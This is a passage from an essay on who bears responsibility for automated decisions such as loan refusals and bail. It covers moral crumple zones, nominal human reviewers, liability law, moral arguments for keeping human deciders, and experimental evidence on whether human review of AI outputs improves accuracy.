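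The pilots had some control, since lowering the nose early enough could have saved the aircraft, and a stall warning sounded repeatedly. A person who makes a serious mistake is still in a moral crumple zone if she takes more of the blame than her share of control justifies. Elish chose a few famous accidents to explain the idea, so her work doesn't show how often this happens.

### What a required reviewer adds

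Matthias considered having a human expert check every output and take responsibility for it, and called this "the trivial solution". His example was software that detects lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. He argued that if an expert were available for every machine, nobody would need the machines. He did not consider a bank that no longer needs a loan officer to decide on loans but is required by law to have one sign the decisions.

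Suppose the officer has to confirm 400 refusals in an eight-hour day. He has 72 seconds for the baker's application, too little time to find out about her operation. By Himmelreich's test he controls this refusal, because the letter goes out if he clicks and stays in the queue if he doesn't. But he doesn't know the facts that would give him reason not to click. The head of lending knows roughly how many mistakes to expect but can't stop this one. Requiring the officer's signature has therefore added a second person who has part of what responsibility requires, but still nobody at the bank has all of it. If the baker or a regulator blames the officer because his name is on the letter, he is in a moral crumple zone.

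A reviewer could fairly be blamed for a decision if he had twenty minutes for each file, a telephone and a manager who didn't count overrides against him. There would be no gap in responsibility, because he would actually have made the decision. Most reviewers probably fall somewhere between him and one who can only approve what the software decided. Their responsibility grows with what they could have discovered and changed, and the people who bought the software and set the daily quota remain responsible for the conditions of the review.

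Sparrow concedes that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid his problem for some time. He expects military competition to gradually end that requirement, because weapons that wait for approval would lose to weapons that don't. He also doubts that it is enough for a human to make the final decision. If a display wrongly marks an aircraft as hostile and the pilot shoots it down, the pilot made the final decision but relied on the machine's classification. The loan officer depends on the software in much the same way, although a bank can give him more time than a fighter pilot has.

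Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous machines do, under a "blank check" proposal. In a bank, that person would be the chief executive, who can turn down the role or withdraw the software, not a junior officer who signs because he needs the job. Accepting responsibility voluntarily would make it fairer to demand an explanation and an apology from her, but it wouldn't make her guilty, so punishing her might still be unjust.

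A nominal reviewer can also help an organisation avoid responsibility. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes the researcher Ben Green's warning that oversight policies let agencies use flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". When the baker complains, the bank can say an officer made the decision, and the officer can say he followed the software.

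### Who pays

Courts can order compensation without deciding which individual deserves blame. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on his ticket. But the airline didn't give the reduction to people who had already travelled, and it refused his claim. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

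No employee had approved the chatbot's answer, and Moffatt had to show only that the company was at fault, not that a particular employee was. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. The case is a limited guide to automated decisions because the tribunal handles small claims, its rulings don't bind other courts, and the chatbot gave information rather than making a decision.

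The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that the directive also provides for disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

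The directive also deals with the learning that worried Matthias. When a court judges whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability merely by showing that the machine taught itself the harmful behaviour.

Suppose defective software calculates too high a dose of a drug, and the overdose damages a patient's kidneys. The manufacturer has to compensate her whether or not a doctor signed the prescription. If a doctor signed it carelessly, the manufacturer still owes her the full amount, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor.

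This works only if the law covers the patient's kind of loss, she can prove her case with the help of any presumptions, and the defendant can pay. Insurance affects whether the defendant can pay, and Bauer mentions that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The patient could then benefit from being able to sue a separately insured doctor as well.

The directive would not help the baker. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Financial loss alone, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough for a claim, so the directive will usually not cover wrongful refusals of loans, jobs or benefits. It also applies mainly to the manufacturer of the software, not to the bank that uses it.

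Her better claim would be under the GDPR, which gives people compensation for financial or emotional harm caused by a breach of data protection law. The CJEU held in December 2023 that courts should presume the firm to be at fault unless it proves otherwise. The baker would still have to show that the bank broke the law, for example by automating the decision when no exception applied, and that this caused her loss. If the bank complied with the GDPR but misjudged her, it would probably owe her nothing, whether the mistake was made by a machine or an officer, because lenders generally have no duty to lend.

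The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make fault easier to prove in national courts, including for losses that the product liability rules don't cover. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a firm had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could often have presumed that its failure led to the system's harmful output. But a careful firm would still have owed nothing. The Commission dropped the proposal in February 2025, and Bauer reports that it has no successor.

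Another flaw in the proposal was that it excluded harm resulting from a person's own assessment when the AI system had only provided advice. Wilson and colleagues argue that this gave firms an incentive to describe their systems as having a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did. A bank might have made itself harder to sue by adding the officer who had 72 seconds for each file.

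### What compensation leaves undone

Danaher accepts that liability without fault, or a public insurance fund, could solve the problem of compensation, but neither would identify anyone who deserves punishment. Payment can also come without an explanation. In Michigan, for example, the state settled with people it had wrongly accused, but two supervisors were immune from similar claims.

A firm may also treat compensation as an ordinary business cost. Suppose the bank wrongly refused 200 people a year and had to pay each of them $500, while a review that caught every mistake would cost $200,000 a year. Compensation would total only $100,000, so the bank would save money by paying it and skipping the review. This would be reasonable if $500 covered the harm. But if those applicants lost an average of $3,000 each, their losses would total $600,000 a year, and the bank would be saving money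 at their expense.

Regulators can hold a person accountable for a system without requiring her to approve each decision. British banks have to assign their main areas of responsibility to named senior managers, whom regulators can fine for failing to take reasonable steps. When TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018, many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using them. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its main supplier properly. Abarca hadn't chosen which customers would lose access, but he could have examined the risk more closely before the move.

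Under a similar approach to automated lending, a regulator could ask the head of lending why nobody had checked whether the software followed the policy on illness. If the answer was poor, the regulator could fine her, even if each applicant's loss was small. The baker might learn why the software had treated her unfairly, although nobody at the bank had considered her application before the software rejected it.

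## Moral reasons for a human decider that do not rest on accuracy

Some people would want a person to decide on loans even if a bank's software made no more mistakes than its loan officers and it was clear who answered for the software. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, defended that view in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Ten years earlier he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it.

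John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had challenged Weizenbaum to say what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy thought there was no such knowledge. Weizenbaum called the question a "monstrous obscenity". In a passage that *Judging Computation* reproduces, he granted that computers can make judicial decisions but held that nobody ought to give them the task. He added that they might even decide correctly, but on grounds that no human being should accept.

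McCarthy wrote a hostile review of the book. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer could become, but that its intelligence must remain alien to some human concerns because a computer learns about the world differently from a person. McCarthy stood by his question, at least for anything one person can reliably teach another. McCarthy (1986) still placed no limit on how well a program might one day understand people.

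If the machine is as accurate as a judge, McCarthy wins the argument about knowledge, because whatever the judge knows has not made her decisions better than the machine's. Weizenbaum therefore needed a reason unrelated to knowledge, and he gave one when he discussed psychotherapy. He opposed therapy by computer even if it "cured" people, as he thought lobotomies did in their way, because he predicted that patients would come to see themselves as objects. He offered no evidence for this prediction. He also complained that many surgeons come to see everyone, including themselves, as objects to cut and sew, so he didn't think a human professional was enough to prevent the harm.

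### Dignity and the data point

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar argument about weapons in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He argued that even if autonomous weapons could obey the law of war and would save lives on average, it might be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill and when. Machines "lack morality and mortality", he wrote, and a person in the sights of one is only a target. He cannot appeal to his attacker's humanity, because no human is deciding whether to kill him.

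Someone hit by an artillery shell from twenty kilometres away can't appeal to anyone either. Heyns could answer that the gunners decided to use deadly force on that occasion, but a commander who sends out an autonomous drone for two hours to attack whatever it finds in a small area makes that decision too. His argument is stronger against a weapon that roams for weeks and picks out people by itself, because it may fire on a day when no human being has thought about killing anyone.

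A human decision can also treat people as objects. In 2006 the German Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) cites the ruling as an example of the Kantian idea that the state must not use people merely as a means. The court objected to what the state would do to the passengers, even though a minister would have given the order.

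Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has written the main sceptical study of the subject. He distrusts the word "dignity", which the US Supreme Court has used in five senses, according to a 2011 survey. He also doubts that people always feel more respected by a human decider. Someone who claims benefits may have to describe her failures to a powerful stranger, who spends a few minutes on her and may dislike her. She may prefer a machine, which can't look down on her. Huq offers this as a possibility and has little data on how often claimants feel that way. People probably differ. The baker might rather explain her operation to a form than to a loan officer who buys bread from her, while another applicant might find the form insulting.

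The complaint about being a data point may instead mean that the machine judges a person by what others like her have done. Huq replies that a machine can take in a lot about one person, and that human deciders generalise too. He makes an exception for decisions that assign blame. Suppose 90 per cent of claimants with a certain discrepancy in their records have lied. A benefits agency can reasonably use that figure to decide whose file to check. But if it uses the figure to find a claimant guilty of fraud, it will reach the same verdict whether or not she lied. An email in which she admits lying is better evidence, because it probably wouldn't exist if she were honest.

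This is a good reason not to punish people on statistics alone. It doesn't settle whether a person or software should decide, since an examiner can rely on the 90 per cent figure and software can read the email.

### Judges who could be judged

Heyns's remark about mortality points to another difference between people and machines. A judge who sends someone to prison could one day go there herself. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy the people who judge should be open to being judged themselves. They would accept robot judges once robots could also be defendants. Their central case is the criminal jury, in which a juror thinks "there but for the grace of god" and the verdict is something citizens impose on themselves.

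*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) describes role-reversibility as a reason to keep some human judgement even if machines become demonstrably better in every practical respect.

Many human deciders, however, run little risk of being subject to the kind of decisions they make. A federal judge with a salary for life will never need unemployment benefits, and a bank's head of lending is unlikely to need a $10,000 loan for an oven. The law would treat them like anyone else if they applied, but such a remote risk can hardly make them more careful. Jurors fit the argument better because a court draws them from the same public as the defendant, and they return to it after the trial.

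Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes a more general objection. He accepts that role reversal matters while judges are human, but thinks it serves other ends, which a society with AI judges might achieve by other means. For example, if the aim is to stop people from imposing harsh punishments lightly, it may be enough that the legislators who approve a sentencing program are subject to it themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that legislators approve a program once, in general terms, and never have to imagine changing places with a particular defendant. Whether this difference matters depends on whether one values the act of imagining for itself or for the restraint it produces.

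### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez see mercy as one reason to keep a human decider. They consider it essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle.

This seems wrong at first, because a program could learn when judges have reduced sentences out of compassion and reduce them in similar cases. Sympathetic facts have so far affected language models' decisions much less than judges' decisions, but that might change, and a prisoner released three years early benefits equally whether a person or a program made the decision.

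Huq defines mercy as an official's use of discretion to soften a consequence that the law would otherwise impose. Nobody has a right to it. If a program takes two years off the sentence of every defendant with a dying parent, any of them can demand the reduction, and a court that refused it would be making an error. The reduction has become part of the rule, so Henderson and Brennan-Marquez are probably right that a machine applying a fixed policy can't show mercy in the strict sense.

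It is less clear that defendants are worse off when a rule replaces a judge's mercy. A rule that makes allowance for a dying parent helps the defendant who is surly in court as well as the one who cries. Judges may feel more compassion for defendants who resemble them, and the others can't appeal against a lack of sympathy. Huq adds that mercy is a poor basis for a right to a human decision because it is a gift, and that American criminal justice shows little of it.

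He also mentions that an official can sometimes show mercy after a machine has decided. A state could let software set sentences and give a board the power to shorten any of them. If the board were generous and easy to reach, this would preserve mercy without requiring a human to approve every sentence.

### A hearing and a reason

People often want a hearing even if it won't change the result. Huq doubts that this wish could support a right to a human decider. In criminal trials, where American law protects participation most strongly, lawyers usually speak for defendants, who may find the procedure as baffling as an algorithm. If software could explain a decision better than an official, the remaining wish for a human listener might be "little more than an aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share.

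When the baker tells a loan officer about her operation, she may want him to acknowledge that she isn't careless with money. Software can print the words, but it is hard to see how they could count as acknowledgement unless someone at the bank meant them. An officer who has already decided to refuse her and listens out of politeness doesn't give her much acknowledgement either.

A hearing can also bring out facts. Huq discusses the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost a chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Cases like hers make a human reviewer seem obviously worthwhile, but Huq gives several reasons for caution:

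- Many rules list the facts that count, so anything else an applicant says is legally irrelevant.
- Those who appeal may be the confident and well informed, who are not always the people with good cases.
- A reviewer can't easily tell honest applicants from dishonest ones, and money that goes to the dishonest is lost to others in need.
- Correcting one file leaves the faulty database as it was, whereas an audit could help everyone in it.

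The last point is the most important and the most open to question. An audit next year won't get Taylor housing this month. Auditors also need to know where to look, and Huq acknowledges that they can learn this from individual complaints. Robodebt ended after one woman challenged her debt. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) therefore proposes an individual right to contest automated decisions in addition to general oversight of the systems. Such a right requires a person to hear the challenge, but the original decision can still be automated.

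The wish for reasons raises a similar problem. According to Huq, a machine's decision does have reasons, which its designers supplied when they chose its goal and data. He points out that human officials often give no reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. But the designers' reasons are general. They may explain why the bank counts falling sales against applicants, while the baker wants to know why it did so in her case, when surgery had caused the drop.

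Software can now write reasons for decisions in individual cases, and Nevada planned to use it for appeals over unemployment benefits. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) quotes the hope that rulings would take five minutes instead of three hours. The tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommends a result and provides its own analysis, and a human referee signs or revises the decision. A referee who writes her own reasons has to find some she can defend, and she may change her mind if she can't find any. If she signs the tool's reasons, she can skip that work, and the claimant gets a document that looks the same and perhaps reads better.

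### Officials who can refuse

The public has a stake in whether a human decides, as does the person whose case it is, because officials are subject to democratic authority. A government that uses human officials needs their cooperation, and they can resign, leak a document or refuse an order they think illegal. Replacing them with software removes these obstacles. Huq accepts that human involvement can be useful friction. For example, a human role in drone strikes might prevent the number of strikes from rising rapidly.

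He sees other public benefits in leaving a law's goal partly open, which full automation doesn't allow because someone has to specify the goal completely. Officials and judges can adapt an open goal to cases the legislature didn't foresee, and the legislature doesn't hold all the power itself.

But an official who resists bad policies can also resist good ones. If voters elect a government that promises to pay disability benefits more generously, a sceptical caseworker can go on refusing claims, whereas software will apply the new rule immediately. Federal judges in the United States gained more freedom in sentencing after the Supreme Court made the national guidelines advisory in 2005. According to Huq, the differences between judges then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled, so a defendant's sentence depended more on which judge he got, although voters had not asked for this.

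Huq therefore treats these benefits as a matter of institutional design. A court that can suspend a program, a legislature that has to renew it and auditors who publish its errors might restrain a government better than thousands of caseworkers. An individual right to a human decision is a weak check on state power because scattered people with little money have to use it one by one. This seems right for decisions about ordinary benefits and permits. It is less convincing for uses of force, such as arrests or attacks, because a soldier can immediately refuse to fire, while a court may take months to suspend a program.

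### A right to a better machine

Huq concludes that people would do better with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system would have to avoid flawed training data and meet the usual standards of its industry. It would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details to later work. Under this right, Catherine Taylor could complain that the system that misjudged her was badly made, but not merely that it had made a mistake, since a well-made system can still err, just as a fair criminal trial can convict an innocent person.

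The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* treats this as a reason to seek better decisions, whether from people or machines, and says the public may one day demand machine decisions. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that even if people decide badly, it doesn't follow that machines should decide, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that comparing people with machines in this way leaves out.

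Huq agrees with them more than his title suggests. His argument covers decisions that are mainly predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and that governments make often enough to have good data. In 2020, he considered machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element and expected them to remain so for the foreseeable future. Machines have since become much better at predicting what people would decide, including on ethical questions, so the technical limit he relied on has weakened. Anyone who still wants a person to weigh compassion against the law will need one of the moral arguments that he found insufficient.

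### The people who suffer the extra errors

If the machine is exactly as accurate as a person, keeping the person only takes more time and money. Once the machine is more accurate, other people also suffer from mistakes that the person makes and the machine would not have made.

The bank in the earlier example refuses 10,000 applicants a year, 300 of them wrongly if loan officers decide and 200 if software does. If each wrongful refusal costs the applicant $3,000, keeping the officers costs applicants 100 × $3,000 = $300,000 a year, or $30 for each person refused. If a human decision is worth more than $30 to the average refused applicant, the applicants as a group are better off with the officers.

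This cost is spread unevenly. Most of the 10,000 applicants get a human decision and lose nothing, but 100 lose $3,000 each. Nobody can pay them back, because nobody knows which of the 300 the software would have approved. Before applying, everyone faces the same small extra risk, so the bank could tell applicants the two error rates and let them choose between a human and the software. That would respect those who value a human decision and spare the rest the extra risk. It works less well if only the confident applicants choose wisely, while frightened ones pick whichever option sounds familiar.

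Sometimes the risk of having a human decide falls on someone other than the person being judged. Huq cites research on domestic violence cases in which about 20 per cent of the defendants whom judges released reoffended. The researchers estimated that relying on a model could halve that figure. A defendant may have an interest in facing a human judge, but the partner he might attack bears part of the risk and has no say in it. However, a model can lower reoffending partly by keeping more people in custody, which harms those who would not have reoffended.

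Flint, Michigan, dropped a machine-learning tool for finding dangerous water pipes in 2018, after pressure from residents. Huq reports that the human method that replaced it found far fewer dangerous pipes for the same number of attempts. Residents were entitled to influence how their city spent its money, but each hole dug in the wrong place delayed the replacement of somebody's lead pipe. Nobody's dignity depends on whether a person or a machine chooses where to dig, so there was little reason to accept the delay.

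### What people think of machine judges

People's attitudes to machine deciders differ from the arguments above, because people may object for bad reasons or for reasons they can't state. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, a 2018 paper by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reports nine studies. In the first six, participants objected more to driving, legal, medical and military decisions when a machine made them. The objection was associated with a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. In two of those studies, participants disliked the machine's role even though the decision turned out well.

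Bigman and Gray then tried to make machines more acceptable in three ways: limiting them to advice, describing them as more able to feel, and describing them as more expert. Some of these helped, but the aversion was hard to remove.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments on whether people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. The cases included a refund for a damaged camera, bail before trial and a sentence for manslaughter (US National Center for State Courts, 2023). The person before the court lost each time, so a favorable outcome could not influence the answers. Participants considered the human judge fairer. The gap shrank if the AI judge held a hearing or gave an interpretable decision, and in some circumstances participants thought the AI proceeding was no less fair than a human one.

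People seemed to see human judges as fairer mainly because they believed a human would decide more accurately and consider the case more thoroughly. Doubts about whether the litigant could speak or whether the judge understood her mattered less. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia conclude that the public does not see human judges as having an irreducible advantage in fairness. In that case, much of the preference for human judges would be unwarranted if machines really were as accurate. The preference may be firmer for clergy and therapists, as the Harvard survey of occupations suggested.

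Later experiments have tested the arrangement that most laws now favour, in which a person decides with a machine's help. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) used stories about policing, school admissions and refugee placement, with four degrees of human involvement. Participants rated machine predictions with a large human role fairest, ahead of people deciding alone, and full automation least fair. Beliefs about accuracy explained part of the difference here too.

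*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants considered sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation. Giving a human the final say removed at least part of the fairness gap between the algorithm and the human judge.

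Such results give governments a practical reason to keep people involved. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that people who consider a procedure fair are more likely to see the government as legitimate and to obey the law, although Huq notes that other researchers have questioned the evidence for this. Attitudes also affect which rights come to exist. Shany (2023) finds that past proponents of new human rights justified them partly by broad political support, along with moral claims and an analysis of the problem.

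However, public support for human judges doesn't show that they are morally required. A majority might also feel more comfortable with judges of its own religion, but that wouldn't justify excluding others. Participants in these experiments were also reading about strangers, and someone who has waited eight months in jail for a human judge might prefer a machine that could decide his case tomorrow.

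People may also favour human involvement even when it has little effect on the decision. The participants in the 2026 experiments knew only that a human had reviewed the recommendation and kept the final say. A bank could truthfully say the same of a loan officer who had 72 seconds for each file and never changed a result, and its customers might consider the procedure just as fair.

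## Whether human review improves decisions

A loan officer who never changes a result does not make a bank's decisions more accurate, and one who changes the wrong results makes them less accurate. Researchers measure a reviewer's effect by comparing the decisions of a person who sees the machine's output with those of either a person working alone or the machine working alone. The first comparison shows whether the machine improves the person's decisions, and the second shows whether the person improves the machine's. A bank whose software could run by itself needs the second, but many researchers report only the first.

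### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare different tasks on a common scale, they divided each difference in average performance by the typical spread between participants. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on this scale, a medium to large difference, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

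| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

In a decision task, people choose between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan. Creation tasks, such as writing a text, have open-ended answers. The analysis included only 34 results from creation tasks, so the gain in those tasks may be due to chance.

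The relative skill of the person and the machine mattered more than the type of task. One team gave people an AI system that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine.

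These findings weaken the case for keeping a human reviewer. An operator who would remove the reviewer on grounds of accuracy probably has a machine that is at least as good as the reviewer, and in the experiments people did the most harm when they could overrule a better machine. The experiments also resemble what most laws require, since a person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of them. However, the results varied widely, and some participants were students or online workers with no training as reviewers.

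Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 the agents had included 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the 0.35 figure rests on much less evidence. The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers themselves, and the agents may have made mistakes elsewhere. Still, the two analyses show the same pattern despite sharing almost no studies.

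In a 2024 experiment, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 typically scored 76 per cent, and doctors with only their usual resources 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could consult it mostly didn't use its better answers.

### Radiologists who saw the AI's estimate

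In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients. For some readings, the radiologists also saw an AI system's estimate of the chance that the patient had a given condition. For some readings, they also saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. The researchers judged each reading against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

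The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. The radiologists also had useful information that the AI lacked: the clinical history, which brought their estimates 4 per cent closer to the specialists' view. When they could see the AI's estimates, they moved about 18 per cent closer to them, but their average accuracy didn't improve.

Agarwal and colleagues blame two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both estimates were based on the same X-ray. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow and then learns that the AI puts the chance of disease at 60 per cent may think this confirms her suspicion, when the AI's estimate is based only on the same shadow. As a result, the AI's estimates helped when they were confident and did harm when they were uncertain.

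The researchers then calculated that a hospital should send most patients either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate, and few to a radiologist who does. Correctly combining the AI's estimate with the radiologist's judgment would have added little accuracy. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85 and the combination would have scored 0.88. The paper is recent, but the AI dates from 2019, and a better one might leave the radiologist even less to add.

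### Judges who overruled a recommendation

The experiments above used simulated tasks, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 real bail cases from a large city in the eastern United States between October 2016 and March 2020. A points system scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The 62 judges were free to disagree, and they overrode 12 per cent of release recommendations and 54 per cent of detention recommendations.

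To find out whether the overrides helped, the researchers had to estimate what would have happened if the system had decided alone. This was difficult because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges almost at random among people arrested at the same time and place, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Those judges' cases show roughly how everyone below that score would behave if released. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate the misconduct rate the system would have produced at any level of leniency.

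They then compared each judge with the system at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 83 per cent of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the system had released the 83 per cent with the lowest scores. Without this step, a lenient judge would look unskilled just because she released more people.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the system would have done alone, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the system. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

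This is stronger evidence about required review than most experiments provide, because the judges' decisions had real consequences and the comparison is with the machine alone. But the comparison counts only missed court dates and new arrests. The judges were legally required to consider nothing else, but a judge who released a sick man out of pity would appear as a bad forecaster. The court also couldn't solve the problem by letting only the best judges override the machine, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones.

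### Reviewers and biased advice

Legislators often hope that a human reviewer will stop a machine from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in 2023 with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Members of the public first did timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose which person in each pair to hire or lend to, earning more if they chose well.

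About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told users which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems to the same extent. Those who decided alone favoured women somewhat. That preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair system did not remove the nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

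That conclusion comes from comparing people who had AI advice with people who had none. The reviewers would look better if compared with the machine alone. Even when the system clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, whereas the generic system alone would always have done so. They therefore reduced the effect of its preference for men. But they reduced the effect of the fair system's advice just as much, so they can't have been singling out the discriminatory recommendations. Most would also have earned more by always following the AI.

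Researchers found a similar influence in an experiment at the University of Washington. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five had equal qualifications but differed in signs of their race. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, some participants received moderately or severely biased advice. One remedy the team identified reduced the bias by 13 per cent.

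### Hotline staff who caught wrong scores

Workers at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. The county records about 15,000 calls a year and can't investigate them all. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explains that the county's software estimates the chance that an investigation would end with the authorities removing the child from home. Staff see this score when they decide whether to investigate.

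For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to compare how staff responded to correct and incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* adds that staff drew on their experience and outside information to investigate some cases despite low scores.

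With full automation, the county would have acted on every wrong score. But these were scores the software had miscalculated, so the study doesn't show how well staff correct a score that is properly calculated but misleading. It also doesn't measure how many children were safer because staff reviewed the scores.

The workers may have succeeded because they knew things the software didn't. They had the caller's account, which could clearly contradict a low score. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

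### Why reviewers miss a machine's errors

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against the evidence, can lead to two kinds of mistake. A loan officer makes an error of commission if he refuses an applicant because the software recommends it, although her file shows she has repaid the debt that the software counted against her. He makes an error of omission if he misses a problem because the software didn't flag it.

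The tendency to follow a tool's recommendations can be strong. In June 2017, a US government tool for detention decisions stopped recommending release for anyone. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, even though it now made far more of them. Supervisors cancelled out much of that small increase by overruling officers who wanted to release someone.

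But reviewers don't always defer too much. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and the judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. The EU's AI Act requires system designs to support warnings about automation bias. Such warnings could therefore make some reviewers less accurate by encouraging them to disagree when the machine is right.

Reviewers are also more likely to miss a machine's errors when it makes few of them, because people are bad at looking for rare things. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. An officer whose software is right 98 times out of 100 is in a similar position, and may spend a whole morning confirming correct decisions before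 reaching a mistake.

Over the years, a human reviewer may also lose the skill to recognise a machine's errors. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moment when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and stop to ask for permission. Users who receive one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper based on other people's research, and some of the evidence for lost skills is still preliminary.

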